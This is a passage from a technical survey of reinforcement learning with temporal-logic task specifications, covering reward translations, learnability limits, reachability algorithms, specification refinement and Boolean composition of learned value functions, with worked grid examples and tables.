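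The combined reward is meant first to satisfy the acceptance condition of the relaxed product and then to reduce the violation cost. Cai and colleagues prove that it achieves the first aim for suitable values of Λ, β and γ. They recommend a large β to keep violations low, but the proof also requires β to stay below a limit, because if violation costs outweighed the accepting reward, the learner would do better never to accept. The limit depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. Learning is also harder because there are more actions. With three propositions, each movement can be paired with any of eight possible letters or the option for the automaton's jump, so four movements become up to 36 combined actions in every state.

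In the simulations, a robot moved on a 5 × 5 grid with unreliable steps and turns. It had to keep visiting three bases forever, stop at a supply station between visits, and avoid obstacles. One base was behind cells that might contain obstacles. The robot learned to take the risk and visit all three bases when obstacles were unlikely, but gave up that base and kept serving the other two when obstacles were likely. Its behavior changed under the same formula because a likely collision brought a penalty for violating it.

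The last test used a model of a TIAGo service robot in a simulated office with 12 areas. The robot had to keep servicing six rooms forever and never enter a seventh. Even with every door open, no policy could satisfy this formula, because a navigation error in one corridor could always send the robot into the forbidden room. With the relaxed product, the robot still learned a route through all six rooms. When two doors were closed, it learned to service the rooms it could still reach. Cai and colleagues report that this product has 72 states, the 12 areas times the automaton's 6 states. That figure leaves out the record of visited accepting sets, which can take up to 64 values for six sets.

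## What such rewards can and cannot guarantee

According to most of the theorems in the previous section, once some parameter is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. An agent that relies on such a theorem can still fail in three ways. The parameter may be too low, so that the reward and the formula favour different policies. The agent may not find the best policy from a finite amount of experience. Or the formula and its labels may not express what their author meant.

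### Why discounting favours fast routes

Suppose an agent can take either of two routes to a goal. The fast route takes one move, which leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end. The slow route has a door that opens with probability p each time the agent tries it, and a failed try only delays the agent. For any p above 0, the door eventually opens with probability 1, so the slow route is better under the formula F goal.

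If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the fast route has a return of 0.9. The return V of the slow route satisfies V = p + (1 − p)γV, so V = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

| Chance p that the door opens | Average number of tries | Return with γ = 0.99 | Return with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.991 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.840 | 0.981 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.503 | 0.910 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.334 | 0.834 |

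With γ = 0.99, the agent takes the slow route if p is 0.1 but wrongly takes the fast one if p is 0.05. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects that mistake, but the agent still makes it if p is 0.005. For every γ below 1, a small enough p causes the same error. Someone who knew p could choose a suitable γ, but the agent has to learn because it isn't given these probabilities.

A cleverer reward does not help. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no discounted reward gives the right policy for every set of transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history. Their argument, applied to the two routes, goes like this:

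1. Assume that some reward and some γ always work. Consider an environment where the fast route always succeeds and the door never opens. The fast route must then have the higher return, by some margin.
2. Because of discounting, everything that happens after some step t changes the return by less than half that margin.
3. Now let the door open so rarely that it almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps, and let the fast route fail very occasionally. The returns hardly change, so the agent still takes the fast route.
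4. In this new environment, the slow route succeeds with certainty and the fast route does not. The reward has therefore selected the wrong policy.

The same reasoning applies to safety formulas such as G ¬A. It does not contradict the theorems of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al., because the thresholds in those theorems depend on the environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* lists choosing such parameters as one of the main practical obstacles to these methods.

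Discounting can also distort penalties. In an example from *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017), an agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state. A shortcut always passes through a bad state for one step. A slippery path usually avoids bad states, but with probability p the agent slips into one and stays there forever. The slippery path is better because it succeeds with probability 1 − p, while the shortcut never does. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 for the goal and p = 0.1, the agent chooses the slippery path if the penalty per step in a bad state is above 0.16. With p = 0.3, no penalty makes the agent choose it. Being stuck forever is equivalent to 1/(1 − γ) = 5 immediate penalties, so the slippery path incurs 1.5 penalties on average and the shortcut only one, and raising the penalty makes the slippery path even less attractive.

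The product with an automaton solves this problem because it records whether the agent has entered a bad state, so the shortcut can earn no reward, but the agent still prefers to finish sooner.

### Average reward and the translation of 2024

The long-run average reward, the limit of (r₁ + … + r_t)/t as t grows, does remove it. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step after reaching the goal. A finite delay does not change the long-run average, so the slow route is worth 1 and the fast route 0.9. Alur and colleagues use this reward to translate every reachability formula ("eventually reach the goal"), and a similar one for safety formulas.

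They also show that the approach fails for G F b, "visit b infinitely often", if the reward machine reads only labels. The average reward then depends on how often the agent visits b, so the agent may risk failing the task for a chance at more frequent visits, as in Hahn and colleagues' second counterexample. Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine that also reads the environment's states and actions could do better.

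Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, showed that a temporal logic task can be translated into a long-run average reward so that any policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the task. The reward must depend on past moves as well as the current one. For example, suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise stay where it is. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once, returns and stays put earns the same average as a car that never leaves, because a single trip does not affect a long-run average.

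Their translation relies on end components. An end component is a set of states, with some permitted actions in each, where the agent can stay forever and can get from any state to any other. An agent that settles in an end component of the product, and keeps using all its permitted actions, visits all of its states infinitely often. Whether it satisfies the formula therefore depends only on which states the component contains. The reward machine works as follows:

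1. It runs the automaton and records every transition of the product that the agent has made so far.
2. From this record, it computes end components that satisfy the formula and need only one action in each state.
3. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in such a component and takes the designated actions. If the agent deviates, the reward drops to 0 until the agent discovers a new transition.

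The agent earns reward for staying in a suitable loop, regardless of how often the loop passes through b. If a component has an exit that the agent has not yet seen, an agent that stays long enough will almost surely take it, and the machine then updates its record. Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and that the best average reward equals the best probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is therefore within 0.01 of the best probability.

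The machine can be very large, because it has a separate state for every possible record. On the ten-cell grid, with three automaton states and four actions, there are 10 · 3 · 4 · 10 = 1,200 conceivable transitions and up to 2¹²⁰⁰ sets of them. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, a machine about the size of the automaton is enough.

To find the best policy, Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k, and the permitted chance of failure is 1/k². With probability 1, every policy from some round onwards is optimal, but the agent cannot tell when it has reached that round.

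### What an agent can learn from finite data

Ordinary reinforcement learning can offer a stronger, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps this takes may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula permits such a guarantee only if there is a fixed H such that the first H letters of any word determine whether the word satisfies the formula.

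To see why, suppose an agent has tried the door 1,000 times and it has stayed shut. If p is 0, trying again is pointless. If p is 0.0001, the agent would see 1,000 failures with probability 0.90, but would eventually get through if it kept trying. It takes on the order of 1/p tries to distinguish a small p from 0, and the agent doesn't know how small p might be.

Yang and colleagues turn this into a proof with two three-state environments. In both, the agent starts in a waiting room with two buttons. One button leads to the goal with probability p, and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in the waiting room. The environments differ only in which button is which.

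Until a way out opens, the agent's experience is the same in both environments, and no policy succeeds with probability above 1/2 in both. The chance of seeing no exit in N tries is (1 − p)^N. In at least one of the environments, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)^N / 2. Keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that means 16 tries if p = 0.1, 161 if p = 0.01 and 1,609 if p = 0.001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough for every environment. A simulator that lets the agent try any action in any state would not change this.

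The construction extends to every formula without a fixed horizon. Each such formula has a word that ends in an endless loop, and however many times the loop has repeated, a different ending could still reverse the verdict. For example, an agent that stays in C satisfies F C ∧ G ¬A, but it could still enter A after any number of steps. Yang and colleagues put the labels of such a loop on the waiting room, so that, as before, satisfying the formula depends on finding the right button. They also ran several published algorithms, including that of Bozkurt and colleagues, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more steps to find a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten.

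If a formula has a horizon H, an agent loses little by overlooking very rare transitions, because an event with probability p per step occurs within H steps with probability at most Hp. Yang and colleagues prove the other half of the theorem using this kind of finite problem, for which PAC algorithms exist.

A time limit makes any task learnable in this sense, but it also changes the task. If the agent has ten tries and the door opens with probability 0.05, the slow route succeeds with probability 0.40 and the fast route is better. Littman and colleagues proposed a softer limit, in which operators such as "always" expire with a fixed probability at each step. Suppose an agent leaves a good state with probability 0.001 per step. It satisfies an ordinary "always" with probability 0, but if the operator expires with probability 0.1 per step, it succeeds about 99% of the time. With expiry, small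 errors in the estimated probabilities have small effects. For "eventually", expiry amounts to discounting, so the preference for speed becomes part of the formula's meaning.

### Knowledge that restores the guarantee

Keeping the original formula requires knowing more about the environment, but the smallest nonzero transition probability is enough. If it is at least 0.01, an agent that has tried an action 299 times without finding an exit can conclude with 95% confidence that there is none. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that uses this probability, and another by Fu and Topcu that uses the time the process needs to settle into a steady state. These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the number the user supplies. An algorithm can instead report how far its policy may be from the best, but in the worst case the reported interval is uninformative.

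Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, replace the unknown smallest transition probability with a series of guesses. They assume that the sets of states and actions are finite and known, and that the agent can restart a simulator. In stage k, the algorithm sets its guess, the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure all to 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs enough simulations to give a PAC guarantee if the guess is low enough.

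Suppose the true smallest probability is 0.01 and the second-best policy is 0.001 worse than the best. There is such a gap because a finite environment has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. From stage 7, the guess is low enough. From stage 10, the permitted error is below 0.001, so a policy within that error must be optimal. Later stages can still fail, but the chance that any stage after the tenth fails is at most 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + … = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, so the agent eventually produces only optimal policies.

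Le and colleagues' theorem also states that the policies are eventually optimal, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as convergence in value only and present their own result as stronger. Their paper adds a description, in terms of the environment, of when the policies become optimal. Its general bound on the gap between policies is very pessimistic. For reaching C on the slippery grid, the bound is about 10⁻⁸⁶, and the permitted error would not become that small until stage 286.

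Results were much better in practice. On nine standard benchmarks, the policy's success rate stopped changing at a median of stage 2. On one of them, a model of philosophers who share forks, the agent found an optimal policy long before it could show that the policy was optimal, because the upper and lower bounds on the best success rate began to converge only around stage 16.

### Q-learning without a discount

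That algorithm estimates every transition probability. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) avoids these estimates by using ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1. It fixes the value of the goal at 1 and of every dead end at 0, and starts all other Q-values at 0. The Q-table needs one entry for each state-action pair, whereas a full model may need one for each combination of state, action and next state.

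With γ = 1, Q-learning normally cannot determine the value of a loop without rewards. Chang and Bansal exclude such loops by assuming that only the goal and the dead ends belong to end components. (The "MEC" in the title stands for maximal end component, one that no larger end component contains.) Every policy then reaches the goal or a dead end in finite expected time. If the longest expected time is T, an exact update reduces the error to at most 1 − 1/T of its previous size, where the error in each state is divided by the expected time from that state. The factor 1 − 1/T therefore replaces the discount factor, and the agent doesn't need to know T. With suitable learning rates and continued exploration, the values converge with probability 1, and the policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state is eventually optimal.

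The ten-cell grid violates the assumption because an agent can move back and forth between b1 and t1 forever. The standard remedy is to merge each maximal end component into a single state. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, and an agent that has to learn this from experience must again distinguish a small p from 0.

Chang and Bansal tested the method on the same nine benchmarks, after merging components in three of them. A version that replays each episode backwards converged on all nine. The staged algorithm kept its error below 0.01 on only two. It needed 28 million and 930 million samples on those two, compared with 5 and 7 for the new method.

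These figures exaggerate the difference. On six benchmarks, the best policy succeeds with probability 1. The first update of an entry copies the next state's value, so replaying a single successful episode backwards gives the correct value at every step back to the start. On a seventh, the correct value is 0.00002 and the table starts at 0, so the initial estimate is already close. The remaining two are more informative, and the method needed about 10,000 and 10 million samples on them. The comparison also measures the staged algorithm by the midpoint of its bounds, which converge much later than its policies.

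### From reaching a goal to satisfying a formula

Results about reachability carry over to general LTL formulas, even though reachability is a much simpler task. A state in the product is winning if an agent there has a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the formula from the start equals the highest probability of reaching a winning state. Palasamudram and colleagues note that the set of winning states depends only on which transitions are possible, so a graph algorithm can find it without knowing the transition probabilities.

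On the slippery grid, with the formula F C ∧ G ¬A, the pair (b5, q₁) is winning because the agent can stay in C by pushing against the wall. The best probability of reaching this pair is 0.512, as before. If the task is instead to patrol endlessly between the start and C without entering A, no state is winning, so the best probability is 0.

Discovering a single new transition can change which states are winning, so the learner must either know the graph or keep revising it. Hahn and colleagues also turn a formula into a reachability task, by adding a random jump to a target state, but their method requires only that the jump probability be small enough and doesn't require the graph.

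### Wrong labels and coarse formulas

All of these guarantees concern the formula and labels that the agent receives, so a learning algorithm can work correctly and still produce a policy that fails the intended task. Suppose the workshop A on the slippery grid covers b2, b3 and b4, but someone forgets to label b4. The agent then needs only two risky moves above A, so it learns that F C ∧ G ¬A has a best success probability of 0.8² = 0.64. From t4, it can continue to t5 or go down through b4, and both seem equally good. If it continues, its true probability of success is 0.512. If it goes down, it always enters the workshop, so its true probability of success is 0.

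A formula can also be correct but too coarse to guide learning. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives an example with nine rooms, where an agent must reach a middle region and then a goal. The middle region includes a trap from which the agent can never reach the goal. Entering the trap counts as success for the first stage, so an agent trained on that stage alone may enter it.

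Their program, AutoSpec, detects and repairs such problems. It works with SpectRL, a language for tasks of the form "reach this region while staying in that one", which users can join in sequence or offer as alternatives. AutoSpec represents the task as a graph whose edges are separate stages, and an existing algorithm learns a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines sample paths and tries four kinds of change in turn:

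- It shrinks the target region to the part that the agent has actually reached, and removes places where the agent failed from the permitted area.
- It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful paths.
- It restricts the starting region to the side from which the agent tends to succeed.
- It adds a route through another region that already appears in the graph.

Tests on small maps isolated the different problems:

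| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target region contains a trap | Shrink the target region | 15% | 85% |
| Shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Shrink the permitted area | 30% | 75% |
| Route is too long to learn at once | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Goal is out of reach from some starting points | Restrict the starting region | 40% | 80% |

On randomly generated maps with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%, and the average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. All these success rates are below the threshold of 0.99 used in the experiments. The published algorithm adopts a change only if the stage's success rate then exceeds this threshold, so the experiments probably applied the rule more loosely. AutoSpec also needs some successful paths to learn from. A second learning algorithm spread its exploration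 over all the stages at once, and several stages never succeeded, so AutoSpec could not refine them.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every path that satisfies the refined task also satisfies the original one. No policy can therefore satisfy the refined task more often than the original, so the improvement comes entirely from easier learning. AutoSpec can also only narrow a task, not correct one that has the wrong goal. On the grid with the missing label, nothing would lead AutoSpec to exclude b4, because a path through b4 to C counts as a success.

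## Combining learned tasks with "and", "or" and "not", from 2019

With the rewards described so far, an agent has to start learning again whenever the user changes the formula, because the automaton changes too. In the experiments of Bozkurt and colleagues, that meant another 100,000 episodes. Separate research tries to avoid this retraining for Boolean task formulas, which depend only on where the agent ends up. The agent learns a few basic tasks, such as "collect a blue object" and "collect a square", and stores their value functions. When a user asks for a blue square, the agent calculates a value function for the new task from the stored ones and acts on it without further training.

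### "Or" as a maximum

Emanuel Todorov showed in 2009 that value functions can be combined in this way, but only for a special class of problems, and his method needed a model of the environment in advance. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to ordinary reinforcement learning. They assume that every action has a certain outcome and that the tasks differ only in their rewards at terminal states, where an episode ends. The Q-function for "purple or blue" is then the larger of the two stored Q-functions:

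Q_or(s, a) = max(Q_purple(s, a), Q_blue(s, a)).

This is exact because the best way to reach a purple or blue object is either the best way to reach a purple one or the best way to reach a blue one.

They derive the rule as a limiting case of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as random movement, and a temperature τ sets the size of the penalty. The combined Q-function is τ log(w₁ exp(Q₁/τ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/τ)), where the weights w₁ and w₂ sum to 1 and set how much each task matters. For Q-values of 1.9 and 1.6 and equal weights, the formula gives 1.76 at τ = 1, 1.84 at τ = 0.1 and 1.89 at τ = 0.01. As τ goes to 0, the result approaches the larger Q-value and the effect of the weights disappears.

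The test was a video game with six objects, in two shapes and three colours. Each basic task had its own neural network, which received the screen as an 84 × 84 pixel image and trained for 1.5 million steps. The agent could then collect "purple or blue" objects without further training, and it took the shortest path to any of them.

Van Niekerk and colleagues had only an approximate rule for "and" and no rule for "not". To combine "blue" and "square", they averaged the two tasks' Q-functions, a method Haarnoja and colleagues had used in 2018. The agent behaved sensibly but not optimally near beige squares. The average gives partial credit for an object that satisfies only one of the two conditions.

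A better formula for "and" would not have helped, because the stored values lack the necessary information. Suppose a blue circle lies one step to the left of the agent, a beige square one step to the right, and the only blue square ten steps up. The value function for "blue" reflects the distance to the circle, and the one for "square" the distance to the beige square. Neither value at the agent's position would change if the blue square were twenty steps away or in another direction.

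The maximum also fails when actions have uncertain outcomes. In an example from van Niekerk and colleagues, the agent chooses one of three actions and lands in a red, purple or blue state, with a reward of 1 for the right colour:

| Action | Chance of red, purple, blue | Value for "purple" | Value for "blue" | Larger of the two | True value for "purple or blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
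| b | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The combined values favour a or b. Action c is best because it never leads to red, but it looks mediocre for each colour separately.

### A value for every region

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, solved the problem with "and" by having the agent learn more about each task. An extended value function also takes a target region as input, so it stores how good it is to end in each region, including the ones that the task doesn't want. (The paper calls the terminal states goals.) They make these assumptions:

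- All tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, and every action has a certain outcome.
- The tasks differ only in their rewards at terminal states. Everywhere else, the reward for an action is the same in every task.
- A terminal state has one of two rewards: a high one, r_U, if the task wants the agent to end there, and a low one, r_∅, if it doesn't.

The agent learns from an extended reward, which depends on the state s, the target region g and the action a:

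r̄(s, g, a) = r̄_MIN if s is a terminal state other than g, and r(s, a) otherwise.

The penalty r̄_MIN must be large enough that the agent never prefers to end in the wrong region. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set it at or below (r_MIN − r_MAX) · D, where r_MIN and r_MAX are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards and D is the diameter, the number of steps between the two states furthest apart.

In the ten-cell grid, for example, each of the four regions is one goal. As in the paper's experiments, the agent has an extra action, "stay", and the episode ends only if it stays in a region. Each move has a reward of −0.1. Staying earns 2 in a region that satisfies the task and −0.1 in any other. The diameter is 5, so the penalty is −2.1 · 5 = −10.5. Suppose the task is "A or C" and the target is C. Under the ordinary reward, an agent at the start would stop in A after one move, with a return of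 1.9. Under the extended reward, stopping in A gives −10.6 and going on to C gives 1.6, so the agent learns the way to C.

An agent with target g therefore takes the best path to g in every task, whether or not the task wants g. The return is the sum of the rewards along that path, which is the same for all tasks, plus the terminal reward, which depends on the task. This makes it possible to combine extended Q-functions with simple arithmetic, separately for each state, region and action:

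- For "x and y", take the minimum of the two values.
- For "x or y", take the maximum.
- For "not x", add the values for the "everything" task, which wants every region, and the "nothing" task, which wants none, and subtract the value for x.

The rule for "not" works because it changes only the terminal reward. If G is the sum of the rewards along the path and r is the terminal reward in task x, the rule gives (G + r_U) + (G + r_∅) − (G + r) = G + (r_U + r_∅ − r). This counts the path once and switches the terminal reward from high to low or from low to high. The rules for "and" and "or" also leave G unchanged. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the results are the optimal extended Q-functions of the new tasks, so the agent can apply the rules repeatedly to formulas of any length. To act, the agent finds the region and action with the highest value and takes that action.

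### Sixteen tasks from two

Suppose the agent has learned two base tasks on the grid. "Bottom" wants A and C, and "Right" wants C and the B on the right. Each region then has its own combination: C belongs to both tasks, A only to Bottom, the right-hand B only to Right, and the left-hand B to neither. A formula can therefore pick out any set of regions, and four regions have 2⁴ = 16 such sets. From the start, A is one move away, the left-hand B two, and the right-hand B and C four each, which gives these values:

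| Task | A | Left B | Right B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Nothing | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom | 1.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Right | −0.2 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Bottom and Right | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Not Right | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each entry in the row for "Bottom and Right" is the smaller of the two base tasks' values in that column. The highest entry is 1.6, for C, so the agent goes to C, the only region that is a goal in both tasks. In the row for "Not Right", the entry for A is 1.9 + (−0.2) − (−0.2) = 1.9, and the entry for C is 1.6 + (−0.5) − 1.6 = −0.5. The agent goes to A, the nearest region that is not a goal in Right.

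With "and", "or" and "not", K base tasks can yield up to 2 to the power 2ᴷ tasks, while "or" alone yields 2ᴷ − 1, which is 3 for two base tasks. The number of base tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of regions. Six would be enough for 40 regions, since 2⁶ = 64, although a caption in the paper gives 7. With "or" alone, the agent would need 40. The rule for "not" also requires the value functions for "everything" and "nothing".

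"Not" becomes harder to interpret when terminal states can have more than two possible rewards. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 2 and a task gives a region a reward of 1, its negation also gives that region 1. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) extends the theory to such tasks. In its example of a bin-packing robot, "not (pack or unpack all red)" can mean "pack half the red" or "pack or unpack all the blue", depending on the reward bounds the designer sets.

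### Experiments in rooms and with images

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algebra in Four Rooms, a standard grid of four rooms joined by doorways, with a goal at the centre of each. The agent learned two base tasks, "top rooms" and "left rooms", using a version of Q-learning that updates the values for every goal found so far after each move, so it learns about several goals from one path. It could then solve new tasks such as "top or left, but not both" without further training. For "neither top nor left", it went to the bottom right room, which neither base task rewards.

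In 100 repeated runs, an extended value function took more experience to learn than an ordinary one, by a roughly constant factor regardless of how many tasks the agent learned. The method is therefore worthwhile only for an agent that will face enough different tasks.

For the second test, Nangue Tasse and colleagues added a "pick up" action to the video game of van Niekerk and colleagues. The network received one image of the current state and one of the goal. After learning "blue" and "square", the agent could collect blue or square objects, blue squares, and objects that were blue or square but not both. The researchers compared its returns with the best possible ones over 1,000 episodes per task and described its behaviour in the new tasks as optimal.

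Nangue Tasse and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions in Four Rooms by adding small rewards for coming near a goal, letting different tasks end in different states, and making the agent sometimes slip in the wrong direction. Over 100,000 episodes for each of the 16 tasks, most policies were optimal or very close to it, and they concluded that users can ignore the assumptions "with minimal impact". These tests don't support such a general conclusion, because the agent could slip while moving but not while choosing to stay, so a slip could delay it but not end the episode in the wrong room. In the example with red, purple and blue, one uncertain action decides where the episode ends, and the rule for "or" fails.

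*World Value Functions*, a follow-up from 2022, renamed extended value functions "world value functions". It proves that they have "mastery", meaning that they contain an optimal way to reach every goal the agent can reach.

### What lies on the way

Under this algebra, the agent takes the shortest path to a region that satisfies the formula, regardless of the regions it crosses. On the grid, the same region satisfies both C ∧ ¬A and C, so the two tasks have the same value function. From the start, moving right has a value of 1.6 and moving up 1.4, because the high road is two moves longer. The agent therefore takes the low road through A.

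The "stay" action lets the agent cross A without penalty. If entering a region ended the episode, the agent could not cross any region, so it could never reach C, because A and B cut the grid in two.

The assumptions allow every task to have the same lower reward for moving through A. If each move that starts in A has a reward of −1 instead of −0.1, the return is −1.1 on the low road and 1.4 on the high road, so the agent goes around A. But it would then also go around A in the plain task "C", where the user doesn't object to A.

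### Why two value functions are enough

Every number in the table of values above appears in its column under "Everything" or "Nothing". If reaching a region counts as success in a task, the entry comes from "Everything". Otherwise, it comes from "Nothing". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this holds for every task in the algebra, so the agent never needs to learn the base tasks. They credit the observation to Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022), in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, but that paper did not work out its consequences for combining tasks.

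Their method does the logic on sets of regions:

1. The agent learns the extended Q-functions for "everything" and "nothing".
2. For a new formula, a program finds the set of wanted regions, using intersection for "and", union for "or" and complement for "not". For "Bottom and Right", the intersection of {A, C} and {right B, C} is {C}.
3. For each region in the set, the program copies that region's part of the "everything" function. For all others, it copies the part from "nothing".

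Any two tasks would work as well if every region belongs to exactly one of them. In the table, the "Everything" and "Nothing" rows differ by 2.1 in every column, which is the difference between the two terminal rewards, so one row nearly determines the other.

The numbers from 2020 are less impressive given that the agent learns the best path to each region and a formula only selects which regions count. The 16 tasks are the 16 possible subsets of four destinations.

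Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the two methods on grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both learned optimal policies with enough training, but the goal-set method needed fewer episodes per value function. It also combined tasks faster, and its lead grew with the number of goals. In the video game, the base-task method needed fewer training steps per network but more in total, because it trained four networks instead of two. In further tests with sequences of tasks, in a simulated office and with a continuously moving robot, the two methods had similar success rates, and the goal-set method again combined tasks faster. These comparisons used only two or three training runs each, but they agree with the proof that the base tasks add no information.

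### When actions are unreliable

The proof requires actions to have deterministic outcomes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested both methods without this condition by making the agent on the grids slip with a probability of up to 0.5. Both stayed close to the best possible return at low slip probabilities. At higher probabilities, both fell below it, and the base-task method fell further.

They suspect that errors accumulate when a program combines several imperfect value functions, especially with "not", which uses three of them. Applying the logic to sets of goals adds no such errors. The results on the grid with 16 goals fit this explanation. At a slip probability of 0.5, the goal-set method led by 0.51 in average return on formulas that negated 20–40% of the base tasks, and by 1.34 on those that negated 60–80%. In the video game, where only one of the five tasks used "not", the methods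 did equally well.

They also prove that exact combination can become impractical in uncertain environments. Their counterexample has one action for each set of goals, and the action leads to a random member of its set. It costs 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size, so larger sets are cheaper. (The printed definition leaves out the minus sign, but the calculation includes it.) With two goals, X and Y, and a reward of 1 for a wanted goal, the returns are:

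| Action | Cost | Task "X" | Task "Y" | Task "X or Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to X | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to Y | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to X or Y at random | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

Each task has a different best action. An agent that takes the maximum of the values for X and Y chooses a specific goal and gets 0.5 instead of 0.875. With n goals, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, each with its own best action, so 16 goals give 65,535 best actions. No method that takes the maximum over a small collection of value functions can find all of them. This example is a constructed worst case, and the loss can be small in milder environments such as the slippery grids.

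The result of Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof does not cover tasks that penalize crossing different regions on the way to a goal. Their definition gives all tasks the same rewards outside terminal states, so it allows a penalty for crossing A only if every task has it. Suppose "C and not A" had such a penalty, as in the approach that Leahy and colleagues introduced in 2023, and "C" did not. The best path to C could then avoid A in the first task and cross it in the second. The proof depends on tasks sharing the rewards along the path, which these two would not, and the values for C in "everything" and "nothing" could not supply the values for both tasks.

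## Two meanings of safety for combined tasks, 2023 to 2024

In the 2020 algebra, "not A" only stops an agent from ending its episode in A. Leahy and colleagues wanted "not A" to keep the agent out of A throughout the episode, while still letting users combine learned tasks without retraining. They proposed two ways to do this in a June 2023 preprint and revised them for a conference paper, *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024).

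The 2024 paper gives the example of a truck that collects waste from residential and commercial zones and takes it to plants that process ordinary trash, recycling, hazardous waste or some combination of these. The truck must stay out of residential zones when it carries hazardous waste, but at other times a residential zone may be its destination. The 2020 algebra allows a penalty for crossing residential zones only if it applies to every task, so a truck full of recycling would also detour around them.

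Learning every route separately would take M + 2N policies for M pick-up zones and N plants, since each plant needs one route for hazardous loads and one for other loads. With ten zones and five plants, that makes 20. Leahy and colleagues need only six learned tasks, one for each of the five labels and one for avoiding residential zones. (The saving is smaller than it looks, because extended value functions take longer to learn.)

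### Pure, minimum-violation and prioritized-safety paths

The definitions count the non-empty labels that a path produces, one for each region it enters. There are three kinds of path:

- A pure path satisfies the formula and has only one label on its list, that of the region where it ends.
- A minimum-violation path satisfies the formula and has more than one label, and no other path from the same start satisfies the formula with fewer labels.
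- A prioritized-safety path satisfies the formula, never enters a region that the user has explicitly ruled out, and has the fewest labels of all the paths that meet these two conditions.

These versions correct some loose wording in the originals. Leahy and colleagues define a minimum-violation path as a successful path for which no other path has fewer labels, but they don't require the other path to succeed. An agent that never leaves an empty cell produces no labels, so under that wording no path would qualify. The same omission appears in the preprint, the 2024 paper, and *Comp-LTL*, a follow-up on longer tasks by Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy (2024). *Comp-LTL* also gives a correct description in words, in which the agent ends in a state that satisfies the formula and visits no other labelled states on the way if possible, or otherwise as few as possible.

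The preprint's definition of a prioritized-safety path is circular, since it first requires the path to be a prioritized-safety path. The 2024 paper fixes this by defining a safety path as one that satisfies the task formula and has no prefix that satisfies "some bad formula". The user has to choose the bad formula in advance. If any formula were allowed, one could pick a contradiction such as A ∧ ¬A, and every successful path would be safe.

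For the task C ∧ ¬A on the grid, with A as the bad formula, there is an example of each kind:

| Path | Labels in order | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| from t5 straight down into C | C | pure |
| low road from the start | A, C | minimum-violation |
| high road from the start | B, B, C | prioritized-safety |

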